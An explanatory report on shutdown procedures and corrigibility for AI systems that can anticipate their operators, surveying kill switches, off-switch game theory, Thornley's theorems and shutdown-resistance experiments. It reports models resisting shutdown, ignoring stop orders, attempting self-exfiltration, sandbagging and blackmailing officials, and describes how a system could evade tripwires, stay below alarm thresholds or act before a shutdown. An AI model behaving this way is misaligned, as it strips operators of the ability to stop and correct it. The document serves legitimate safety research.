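# Designing shutdown procedures for AI systems that can predict their operators

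## What a shutdown procedure is, and what changes when the system can predict its operators

A shutdown procedure for an AI system is the series of steps by which people stop it. Someone notices a problem, decides that the system has to stop, and gives an order. Staff or machines carry out the order, and someone checks that the system has stopped. The procedure also includes the rules for turning the system back on. A kill switch, which is any means of halting a system on command, is only one part of the procedure.

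Most of the attention has gone to the switch itself. After an OpenAI agent under test hacked a technology company in July 2026, two US congressmen introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). No such switch exists today. Companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful systems run across many of them. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are therefore experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and cut off the resources they run on. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley compares this with a factory, where one big switch shuts off every machine. For AI, he says in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Scientific American, September 2026), the idea is "a little bit more of an aspiration than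 a reality".

Unlike factory machinery, an AI system may also be able to predict what its operators (the people and organisation that run it and can stop it) will notice, decide and do. This ability is operator prediction, and it doesn't require the system to fear being shut down. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that words like desire and fear can obscure the causal question. For shutdown, that question is whether the system's behaviour depends on what its operators are likely to do next.

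### The links of the chain

Take a company that runs an online shop and uses an AI agent to maintain the shop's software. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks of many steps, such as editing files or sending email, with little human oversight. At its core is a model, and the model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what output it produces for a given input. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from some moment in training. Inference is the running of the model to turn inputs into outputs. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes out on the way to its answer. (Apart from the checkpoint, these definitions follow the glossary of Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.)

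The company has downloaded a model's weights and runs inference on servers it rents from a cloud provider. Switching off those servers ends inference, but it doesn't erase the weights or undo anything the agent has already done elsewhere.

Suppose that at three in the morning the agent starts sending customer records to an address that nobody at the company knows. The first step is to detect this. Monitoring software can record the agent's actions, tool use and network traffic, and raise an alarm. Speed matters because the agent may do a lot more before anyone reads the alarm. One safety requirement in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) is that if the AI system works faster than people can detect and intervene, the surrounding system must slow it down or hold back its outputs until oversight catches up.

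The second link is deciding whether to shut down. The engineer on call may have to choose before having all the information, a difficulty Nitzberg also raises. If the transfer turns out to be a legitimate backup, shutting down is a false stop, and the shop is needlessly offline all night. If it's a leak, waiting until morning is a missed stop.

Then somebody has to give the order to the right party. In *AI Kill Switches* (2026), Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's CSET point out that each level of the technology, from chips and buildings up to software and networks, has its own "intervention owner" with the technical means to cut it off, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. In the example, the company can revoke the agent's passwords itself, but only the cloud provider can cut power to the machines. So the engineer needs to know the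 source of the incident, the least disruptive measure that would end it, who controls that measure and how to reach them.

Executing the order is a separate link because an order can arrive and have no effect. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, saw her own agent start mass-deleting her email. She told it several times to stop, but it carried on, and she had to cut it off herself. Nothing in the account suggests that the agent predicted what she would do. The case shows that a stop order sent to an agent works only if the agent complies, while cutting it off from outside doesn't depend on its compliance.

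The next step is verification, because the agent may have started programs that keep running without it, handed work to another agent, or scheduled a task for next week. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026), a paper from the Australian research agency CSIRO, proposes an independent verifier that looks for running processes, pending tasks and access rights that still work, though its findings cover only what it checks. The paper is about test environments, but the rented servers have the same problem.

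For the last step, the restart, Lu requires a checked configuration and a review of any saved state that the new run will reuse, such as stored instructions or shared memory, because that state could cause the old activity to resume.

### Where emergency stops come from

Industrial machines have long had stop buttons. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard on the emergency stop function, defines the stop as one that a single human action triggers. It must work at all times, override every other function, and stay in force until a person resets it by hand. The reset must not start the machine. The standard also treats the stop as a complement to other safeguards, never a substitute for them.

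One rule for emergency stop buttons transfers badly to AI. Designers must build the stop so that deciding to press the button requires no thought about the consequences, which lets a worker hit it in half a second. For an AI stop order, one of the questions Feldgoise and colleagues list is which measure would end the incident with the least disruption. Answering it requires weighing consequences, because cutting off one chip is very different from cutting off a data centre. The operator of an AI system therefore has to think, and thinking takes time and follows patterns that someone else can learn.

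The other famous ancestor is the scram, a sudden shutdown of a nuclear reactor, usually done by rapidly inserting control rods. *Putting the Axe to the 'Scram' Myth*, by the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, finds it more likely that the word came from Volney Wilson, who was assembling an electrical panel with a big red button. When someone asked what you do after pushing it, Wilson reportedly replied, "You scram out of here." According to legend, the word instead stood for "Safety Control Rod Axe Man", after a physicist who waited with an axe to cut the rope holding a backup rod at the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, on 2 December 1942. Warren Nyer, who told the story about Wilson, belonged to a squad that stood ready to pour a cadmium solution over the pile if everything else failed.

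Reactor scrams and factory stop buttons both rely on the assumption that the machine doesn't anticipate the person at the button. The uranium would have reacted the same way whether or not Nyer's squad was in the room. ISO attributes emergencies to human behaviour, unexpected events and malfunctions, but doesn't list machines that change their behaviour because the button exists.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, makes the same distinction. In an accidental loss of control, such as when many automated systems interact too fast for anyone to intervene, the trouble ends once something breaks the connection between them. For those cases he recommends automatic circuit-breakers, with the scram as a model. For an adversarial loss of control, in which the system adapts and works against the response, he recommends measures that people escalate step by step and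 keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

### Three sources of operator prediction

The first source is published procedures. Many AI developers publish safety frameworks, which typically commit the company to a particular measure if a system reaches a particular threshold. The ISO standard and Lu's designs for stopping an agent are also public. Before it runs for the first time, a model trained on web text may already have learned a good deal about how organisations stop AI systems.

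The second source of information is the system's surroundings. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) compares two kinds of input. A hypothetical test question states that the model is in internal use at an AI company and that an email has announced its weights will be retired tomorrow. A deployed agent instead sees an open safety policy, colleagues chatting in a staff channel, and a folder with notes on how to update internally deployed models. The paper uses this contrast to argue that questionnaires are a poor guide to how agents behave. The contrast also shows how much an agent can learn from an ordinary workspace, though it has to connect the clues itself.

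Models can already do some of this. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) summarises work by Needham and colleagues, who found that language models tell tests from real use significantly better than chance, even after the researchers removed the explicit markers. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) had stated that models can often detect when they are in a test. A model that recognises a test may still be unable to predict what a particular engineer will do, but a prediction needn't be accurate or explicit to matter. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* cites Cotra for the point that a partial, implicit inference about context can be enough to change what a system does.

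The third source is experience of the operators themselves. *Opening the Box Changes the Cat* (2026) describes earlier work in which some models inferred that they were being overseen after a monitor repeatedly and visibly blocked them. The shop's agent might have access to months of incident tickets showing that night alarms get a reply after forty minutes and that nobody has ever shut the servers down in December. Training can also be a source of experience. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward a model for outputs that people rate highly, which at least gives it a lot of practice in what people approve of.

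### What prediction makes possible

A system that can predict a shutdown can act before the trigger (the condition that starts the shutdown or the decision about it). If an agent finds the date of its replacement in its inbox, it can set up processes before then that will keep running afterward. It can do this by delegating and scheduling work, which agents routinely do for good reasons. The 2026 Singapore Consensus reports attempted self-preservation and self-exfiltration (a system copying itself out of its operators' control) in controlled experiments under specific circumstances. A business can also gradually come to depend on a system so heavily that nobody can switch it off safely. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* makes it a design requirement that a deployment never create dependencies that prevent rollback or emergency shutdown. This requirement applies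 even when the dependencies grow without any intention on the system's part.

The system can also keep its behaviour below the level that triggers an alarm. An alarm with a fixed threshold can miss a harmful course of action made up of steps that each look harmless, a difficulty that *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* raises for safety assessments. In capability tests, staying below the trigger is called sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability, possibly to avoid further scrutiny. The law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute had found that models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but had found no evidence yet of models attempting it spontaneously.

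The system can also influence the people who decide whether to stop it. Fortune (2026) reported in April that, in tests by Anthropic, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed officials despite explicit instructions. Anthropic said it had not seen such behaviour in deployment of its Claude models. Of all these findings, blackmail is perhaps the most closely connected to operator prediction, because a threat is only useful if its target is likely to give in. Influence can also be more mundane. The Singapore Consensus notes that developers now use their own models to automate safety evaluation and oversight, so the engineer who decides on a stop may be reading a summary that a model wrote. If the system under evaluation has contributed to the monitoring tools or the criteria, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* recommends that operators quarantine those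 materials and rebuild them from independent sources.

### Designs that need surprise, and designs that don't

Some safeguards, such as a test designed to look like real use, work only while they are hidden from the system. A tripwire, which is a trigger set to fire on one specific forbidden act, often also depends on being placed where the system can't recognise it. Other safeguards work even if the system has their full details. As Lu points out, a network rule that blocks the public internet doesn't depend on anyone guessing the agent's plan. Cutting the power to a server also works even if the software running on it has access to the shutdown procedure.

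Cryptographers have long had a rule for this problem. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers, the second of which was that the system must not require secrecy, so that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". Designers can still keep a design secret under this principle, but they must assume that the other side has it.

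A shutdown safeguard should still hold if the system knows exactly how it works. The safeguard can rely on a secret, but Petitcolas draws the general lesson that every secret is a potential source of breakage, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace. For example, if reviewers read a random tenth of the system's actions, the system can know this and still not know which actions they will read, and the next draw replaces the secret. A hidden tripwire is harder to replace, because once the system has recognised it, the operators have to notice that and build another.

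Lu's silent monitoring benefits from the agent's ignorance but is not meant to depend on it. The monitor collects its records through a one-way channel and reports only to human evaluators, so that the agent has less reason to change its behaviour. Lu adds that the agent may recognise the monitoring anyway, and that the controls must remain effective if it does. Gruetzemacher goes further and wants defences to rest on physical and mathematical limits, so that nobody has to outsmart the system. He also expects some benefit from the system knowing about the defences, since credible countermeasures would make a takeover harder to plan. His argument is about future systems, and he offers no experiment to support it.

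Passing Kerckhoffs's test is not enough. Cutting the power works even against a system that knows about it, but only on servers whose location the operators know, and only for what hasn't left those servers. A system that acts early enough therefore makes the switch irrelevant, even though the switch still works. Lu states that a shutdown can't necessarily undo a change to another organisation's systems or recall information that has already gone out.

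The decision to shut down is probably the link that does worst on the test. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that a local cutoff switch is "probably technically trivial", but that the incentives are against using one because shutting a system down carries competitive and operational costs. Those costs are widely known, and once a system has learned to rely on a company's reluctance to incur them, the company can't replace that reluctance the way an operator can change a password in a minute.

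## What prediction does to a system's reason to accept shutdown

Operators would have an easier job if the system had a reason of its own to let them stop it, but by default it may have a reason to prevent them. A system will usually do worse at its goal, whatever that is, once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This argument assumes only that the system reliably picks the option that serves its goal better, and "prefer" below means only that.

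For about a decade, researchers have looked for designs that outweigh or remove this motive. Some designs work only while the system is unsure what its operators will decide.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues studied a simple game between a human and a robot that is considering one action. The robot can bypass the off switch and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The robot tries to maximize value for the human, but it doesn't know U, only a probability distribution over it.

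Suppose the human is rational and allows the action exactly when U is positive. Waiting then yields the better of U and 0, whatever U turns out to be, so its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. (E stands for the average, weighted by the robot's probabilities.) A robot that doesn't wait has to choose on its average estimate alone. Acting yields E[U] and switching off yields 0. The gain from waiting over the best alternative is therefore

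Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The robot's incentive to leave the off switch working is never negative, because the human knows U, the value of the proposed action to the human, while the robot would have to choose between the action and shutdown without knowing it. The incentive is strictly positive whenever the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the same reasoning as the theorem that free information can't make a decision worse on average. The human's choice carries information about U, which the robot loses if it bypasses the switch.

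For example, suppose the online shop's agent proposes to delete a database that is either clutter (+10) or the only copy of last year's orders (−10). If the agent gives "clutter" a probability of 0.6, waiting for the human's answer is worth 6, because the human allows the good deletion and blocks the bad one. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, so waiting gains 4. At a probability of 0.9 it gains 1, and at 0.99 it gains 0.1. In this range, the gain is ten times the probability that the human says no. When the agent is certain what the human will say, waiting gains nothing, and the agent is indifferent between asking and acting.

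Now let the human make the wrong call 5% of the time, in either direction.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a rational human | Waiting for a human who errs 5% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.95 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

When the agent's chance of being right is 0.99, it serves the human better by bypassing her. The break-even point is 0.95, where the agent is as likely to be wrong as she is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

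They also derive a general formula for the case where the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with the action's value, and C is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of what her decision reveals. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if her interventions were random. Better prediction shrinks σ² and therefore the first term. The first term also shrinks if the human nearly always does the same thing, because her choice then barely depends on U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

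### What the game leaves out

A better predictor is not necessarily worse for its operators. When an action has a 0.99 probability of being good, an agent that bypasses the erring human earns her 0.4 more on average than one that waits. But the agent has only its own estimate of that probability. If it estimates 0.99 when such actions are good only 90% of the time, it still calculates that bypassing her is better, although bypassing yields 8 and waiting would yield 8.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective. Making the agent as unsure as possible therefore doesn't solve the problem. In the paper's simulations, the human got the most value when the agent's uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra deference lost her more value as the number of actions the agent could choose from increased.

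The game also leaves out the losses that waiting would cause in a real company. If the night engineer takes forty minutes to reply and the delay reduces the payoff by more than 0.1, then at 0.99 even a perfectly rational engineer is not worth asking.

The off-switch game's most important assumption is that the robot shares the human's goal. A system with a different goal gains nothing from the human's veto, however well informed the veto is. If it can predict that she will press the switch, the prediction only helps it choose when to act before she does. The game therefore gives no reason to expect deference from a system whose training has gone wrong, which is the kind operators most need to stop.

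Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note as another limitation that the robot learns about the goal only from the human's press of the switch. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, get the information elsewhere, and then decide. An agent that can read staff chat and old incident tickets has such sources. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to many steps and drops the uncertainty about the goal. Its AI system chooses at each step between acting and asking, and it asks when risks are high because it has learned that doing so earns more reward. Its deference therefore doesn't fade as it learns more about the human's goal, but does depend on the quality of the rewards.

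### When the system and the human know different things

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side only part of this information. In its main example, a human wants to delete some files with an AI assistant's help. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

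| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well. The assistant then bypasses the off switch half the time, even though both players are rational and want the same thing. Part of the reason is that a human who knows this policy can infer that the code is modern whenever the assistant asks.

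Garber and colleagues also prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the assistant knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. The second case is the limit of operator prediction, at least for knowledge of the situation. The assistant can reach it without knowing the full truth, as long as it knows everything its operator could tell it.

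Giving the operators better information can make the assistant defer to them less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the full number, the assistant runs one of the two kinds of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. In another example, adding one message to those the assistant can send changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

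Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores what the assistant's decision to ask implies. They regard this as closer to how people behave when they can't coordinate beforehand. Giving this human more information can lower the payoff, so an assistant that works entirely in her interest may have a reason to show her less. This should concern an operator who depends on the system's own reports. All of this assumes a single decision and free human feedback, so the examples prove that such cases exist but not how common they are.

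### Keeping interruptions out of what the system learns

The off-switch game gives the system a reason to accept a stop, while other designs try to remove its reason to resist. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) considered how interruptions affect what a system learns. If people halt a learning robot every time it enters a certain corridor, it collects less reward there and may learn to avoid the corridor or the people.

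Their solution, safe interruptibility, models an interruption as a forced change in the agent's own policy. According to *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), the key is to treat the change as internal to the agent instead of something the environment does to it. This works with off-policy learning, in which an agent estimates the value of the best course of action even while following a different one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that such an agent ends up with the same optimal policy as it would have without interruptions, if they are not too frequent. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) notes that safe interruptibility is also one of the few proposals that have been tested experimentally.

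The main objection is that safe interruptibility stops interruptions from distorting the optimal policy, but if that policy includes disabling the switch, the agent will learn to disable it. A language model can also learn about shutdown by reading about it, without ever losing reward to it. One reply is that the method solves a different problem and designers can combine it with others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their work complementary to Orseau and Armstrong's because it concerns when the best policy permits a shutdown, while Orseau and Armstrong's concerns when a shutdown leaves learning undisturbed.

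### Making shutdown no worse than carrying on

Utility indifference, which Armstrong proposed and Soares and colleagues developed in 2015, changes the agent's goal. The designers add a correcting term to the agent's utility, the score it gives to an outcome, so that the expected utility of shutting down always equals that of staying on. If the agent expects 8 from staying on and 0 from shutdown, the term adds 8 to the utility of shutdown. If the agent later expects 12 from staying on, the term rises to 12.

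Giving an agent the same score whether or not the engineer presses the shutdown button has an advantage over the off-switch game when the agent can predict its operators, because it doesn't depend on the agent's uncertainty. Even if the agent knows to the minute when the engineer will press the button, that knowledge gives it no motive to change anything.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that at best the agent is indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Thornley (2024) notes in *The shutdown problem* that if two options are exactly equal for an agent, any improvement to one of them makes the agent strictly prefer it. So the agent would disable the switch if doing so also freed some memory for its task.

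Indifference also falls short of what Soares and colleagues wanted. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists their four conditions for a corrigible agent: it tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, it doesn't manipulate or deceive them, it tends to repair safety measures that break, and it preserves their ability to correct it as it changes. A merely indifferent agent has no reason to repair a broken button, or to build one into a new system it sets up. One reply is to ask for less, as Thornley's own definition does by leaving out repair, which operators could do themselves. That answers the objection about repair, but the agent is still indifferent to whether it is shut down.

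### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His three theorems show why such an agent is hard to design.

They begin with an agent that can affect the shutdown button. If it leaves the button alone, it expects a press with probability g. If it tries to prevent a press, it expects one with a lower probability f, and if it tries to cause one, with a higher probability h. These probabilities are the agent's beliefs, so the setup already includes predictions about the operator. Thornley says DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero is easy to shut down partly because it doesn't know that anyone could do so.

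By the First Theorem, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to cause it. For a simple maximiser of expected value, the incentive to prevent a press is g − f, the reduction in the chance of a press, times the difference in value between staying on and shutting down. If staying on is worth 10 more and the agent can lower the chance of a press from 0.3 to 0.1, doing so is worth 2. An agent that understands its operators can look for actions that make g − f large.

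The Second Theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed. According to the Third Theorem, an agent patient enough to be useful will accept losses now to influence whether the button is pressed later, and the more patient it is, the greater the losses it will accept. This is awkward for anyone who wants an agent to work on a project for weeks, because the same patience gives it a reason to prepare for a shutdown that is weeks away.

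Thorstad objects that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing could be very bad, and an agent that takes the request seriously may come to prefer shutdown. Thornley also assumes that the agent cares only about what follows from interfering with the shutdown button, not about the interference itself. An agent with some respect for human wishes would not fit that assumption once someone had asked it to stop.

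Thornley's answer, in effect, is that training may fail to give agents such respect. He argues that alignment, getting agents always to do what people want, has been difficult and may remain so. Thorstad replies that an agent that sometimes disobeys is very different from one that ignores an emphatic warning of catastrophe. Experiments, such as the shutdown tests in *ShutdownMod* (2026), are needed to find out how far current models go in disobeying. But Thorstad's argument, which appeals to the off-switch game, is also weaker when the agent can predict the request, because a request changes an agent's beliefs only to the extent that it is unexpected. An agent that predicted the request and still preferred to carry on will learn little when it arrives.

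### Training a system to be neutral about when it shuts down

Thornley uses his theorems as a guide to solutions, since an agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of their conditions. He chose to drop completeness, the condition that for any two outcomes the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Without it, an agent can have a gap, where it prefers neither outcome and still prefers neither after one is slightly improved. The proposal uses such gaps to try to avoid the weakness of utility indifference, which relies on an exact tie that a small improvement to either outcome would break.

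The agent should have preferences only between courses of action that end in shutdown at the same time. If it is offered a short run and a long run, it picks one at random and then does the best it can within that run. Thornley proves that this pattern, together with other conditions, implies what he calls neutrality, meaning that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability from one shutdown time to another. Cullen and colleagues compare its behavior, roughly, to that of a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any moment. Even if such an agent predicts its operators perfectly, it has no use for the prediction when it comes to shutdown.

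To train this behaviour, the researchers put the agent through the same situation many times and multiply its reward each time by a factor:

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (c/m)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, i counts the rounds, a is how often the agent has already chosen this run length, and k is the number of lengths on offer. The fraction c/m is what the agent achieved divided by the most it could have achieved in a run of that length. With λ at 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run twice would get 0.9 times the normal reward for choosing it a third time, and about 1.11 times the normal reward for choosing the short run. Because the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it can't alternate between the lengths, so the best it can do is choose at random.

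*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* first tried this on simple agents that collect coins on a grid. Cullen and colleagues then moved on to neural networks and language models. They later found that the order of the answer options had caused part of their language-model results, and they reran those experiments. The 7 October 2026 update to *Towards shutdownable agents* reports neutrality scores, where 0 means that the agent always picks the same run length and 1 means that it picks between two lengths with equal probability. On grids they had not seen in training, agents with the new reward scored about 0.75, while agents with an ordinary reward scored 0. The agents with the new reward were also 11 to 17% better at collecting the coins available in the run length they chose.

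Four small language models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 after training, compared with less than 0.06 after ordinary fine-tuning. They almost always chose the better piece of work for a given run length.

The more telling test let the models give something up in exchange for influence over their shutdown. In one example, a model has to summarise a legal case and faces a 65% chance of early shutdown. It can write a script that lowers the chance to 25%, but this takes two points off the quality of its work no matter when shutdown comes. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an ordinary maximiser writes it and a neutral agent doesn't. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the new reward lowered the share of answers that made such a trade by 5 to 20 percentage points, and by 17 to 27 points when there was little to gain from it.

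These are real effects in a setting that the models had not trained on. However, they fall well short of the "never" in the definition of neutrality. The models also chose from a list of options with the probabilities written out, which is very different from having to work out for themselves what their operators will do.

Thorstad objects to how much performance a neutral agent gives up. The agent does its best within each run length but ignores that it could choose the length, much like a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he is better off not paying. Even if pressing a button would give the agent time to collect a hundred times as many coins, it presses only half the time. Thorstad calls this loss of performance for the sake of safety a "safety tax" and doubts that the evidence of shutdown resistance justifies it.

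Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning, but reply that an agent that always picks the longer run is liable to resist shutdown. They expect the loss of ordinary usefulness to matter less in deployment, where an agent usually can't set the length of its run and a neutral one takes the odds of shutdown as given. This is plausible for an agent that cleans up a database, but less so for one that ought to ask for another day when the job needs it.

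### Making shutdown the system's first goal

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (March 2026), Conitzer explored giving an AI system the primary goal of being off. The system would do useful work only when it could not achieve that goal. Earlier papers had discussed agents that seek their own shutdown, and *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* raises the objection that such an agent is fairly safe but not very useful. Conitzer's answer is to put the off button where only a dangerous system could reach it.

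The system runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are enclosures that limit what software can affect. The designers make the outer one as strong as they can. They deliberately make the inner one weak, so that any worrying ability would be enough to escape it, and put a simple, fast off button just outside it. If they are worried about unrestricted web access, for instance, they can set up a website that shuts the system down on the first visit, and tell the system about it. The system does its work unless it can get out of the inner sandbox, in which case it switches itself off.

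Conitzer describes this as a tripwire that the AI wants to trigger. Unlike a hidden tripwire, it works only if the system knows exactly where the wire is, so it satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle.

Operator prediction could also cause trouble if a system prefers to be shut down. By Thornley's First Theorem, such an agent will try to cause shutdown, and if it knows what alarms its operators, it could use that to get them to press the button. Conitzer worries about manipulation too, and about a system taking drastic steps in the world to make sure it stays off. The remedy is to make the approved exit easier than the alternatives. To prevent manipulation, the inner sandbox could open to a system that solves puzzles about what other people are thinking, provided that the puzzles are easier than real manipulation. The designers would have to judge the relative difficulty correctly for every dangerous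 ability, including those they haven't thought of.

Conitzer says a proof of safety would have to assume that, for every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is already enough to leave the inner sandbox. It would also have to assume that developers test a system between those two levels before they build a more powerful one, that this system presses the button at once even though training may have given it some other goal, and that people stop building stronger systems after it does.

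Conitzer concedes that these assumptions are strong. The last one concerns only the operators, who would have a strong commercial reason to keep switching the system back on, each time in a slightly stronger sandbox. The system could also find the exit too late. If it works for years first, people may come to depend on it completely. Conitzer therefore suggests that the exit should, where possible, be a puzzle that a system solves either right away or never.

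## How current models behave when they face shutdown

Thornley's theorems apply to agents with stable preferences, and language models may not have them. Several groups have therefore staged shutdowns and counted how often models interfere. The main dispute is over why the models interfered and how much operators can learn about a real shutdown from a staged one.

### Palisade's shutdown experiment

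In 2025 Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, each of which the model had to request with a command. Partway through, the model received a warning that its next request would run a script that shut it down, so obeying meant leaving the job unfinished. Palisade counted a run as resistance only if the model still answered more problems.

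According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Palisade then added an instruction to the user's message telling the model to allow the shutdown. The rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when Palisade specified that the instruction held even if it interfered with the task, and to 2% when Palisade also stated that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction."

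Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* instead reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter prompting. The difference is probably due to where the instruction was placed. Thorstad's figures are for instructions in the user's message, but Palisade also tested the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. If so, this is awkward for operators, because a company would naturally put a rule about shutdown in the system prompt.

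Developers have since released newer models, so these rates are not reliable estimates for systems running today. The more lasting result is that the rates shifted substantially when Palisade changed a sentence or two.

### Ambiguous instructions or a motive to continue

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) rebuilt the task at Google DeepMind and read Gemini 2.5 Pro's chain of thought. They concluded that the user had told the model both to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, without making clear which instruction took priority. They tested this by changing the instructions and running each version 1,000 times.

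| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about shutdown until the warning arrives | 7% |
| Advance notice that a shutdown message may come and that it must comply | 84% |
| Advance notice that shutdown comes before all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, plus the news that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original wording, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

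The 7% covers only the runs where Gemini complied immediately. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted all other runs as failures, including those where the model first looked around and then complied, so the other 93% were not all sabotage. In some failed runs the model did nothing, apparently because it thought this was how to accept a shutdown. The instructions behind the third row therefore also told it how to comply. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time under the last three conditions, in 500 runs each.

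In a second analysis, Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined whether the model took the shutdown message for part of the real challenge. They had Gemini classify the reasoning in the failed runs, and people checked a sample. This interpretation appeared in 33% of the failures without advance notice and 89% of the failures with it, even though the notice was a fairly clear instruction. Advance notice cut the failures without this interpretation from about 620 runs to fewer than 20, but cut those with the interpretation only from about 310 to 140. One of the researchers compares this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early, and the player assumes the voice is part of the game. The analysis lacks a matching figure for the runs that complied, so it doesn't prove that this interpretation caused the failures.

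Palisade accepts much of this. It says that a drive to complete the task explains a substantial part of the resistance, and that it never claimed models have an overall survival motive. But it also found that the instruction about precedence did not eliminate resistance in every model. And it doubts that finding such an instruction proves much, since a long enough search can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour. It also matters how hard the researchers had to search for the behaviour itself, and Palisade says it found shutdown resistance in roughly the second thing it tried.

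Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran Palisade's clearer prompts in their own environment and confirmed that those prompts worked less well than their own. They took this as further evidence that the models are very sensitive to wording, and said that neither set of results rules out a mild preference for self-preservation.

In the discussion under the DeepMind researchers' post, one reader objected that a survival instinct was never the worry, since Russell's coffee-fetching robot doesn't have one either and would resist for a reason close to what the models wrote in the maths task. One of the researchers replied that the source of the goal matters a great deal. Operators can write a constraint in ordinary language that takes priority over a goal from the prompt, but that won't work if the model carries a goal of its own from one context to the next.

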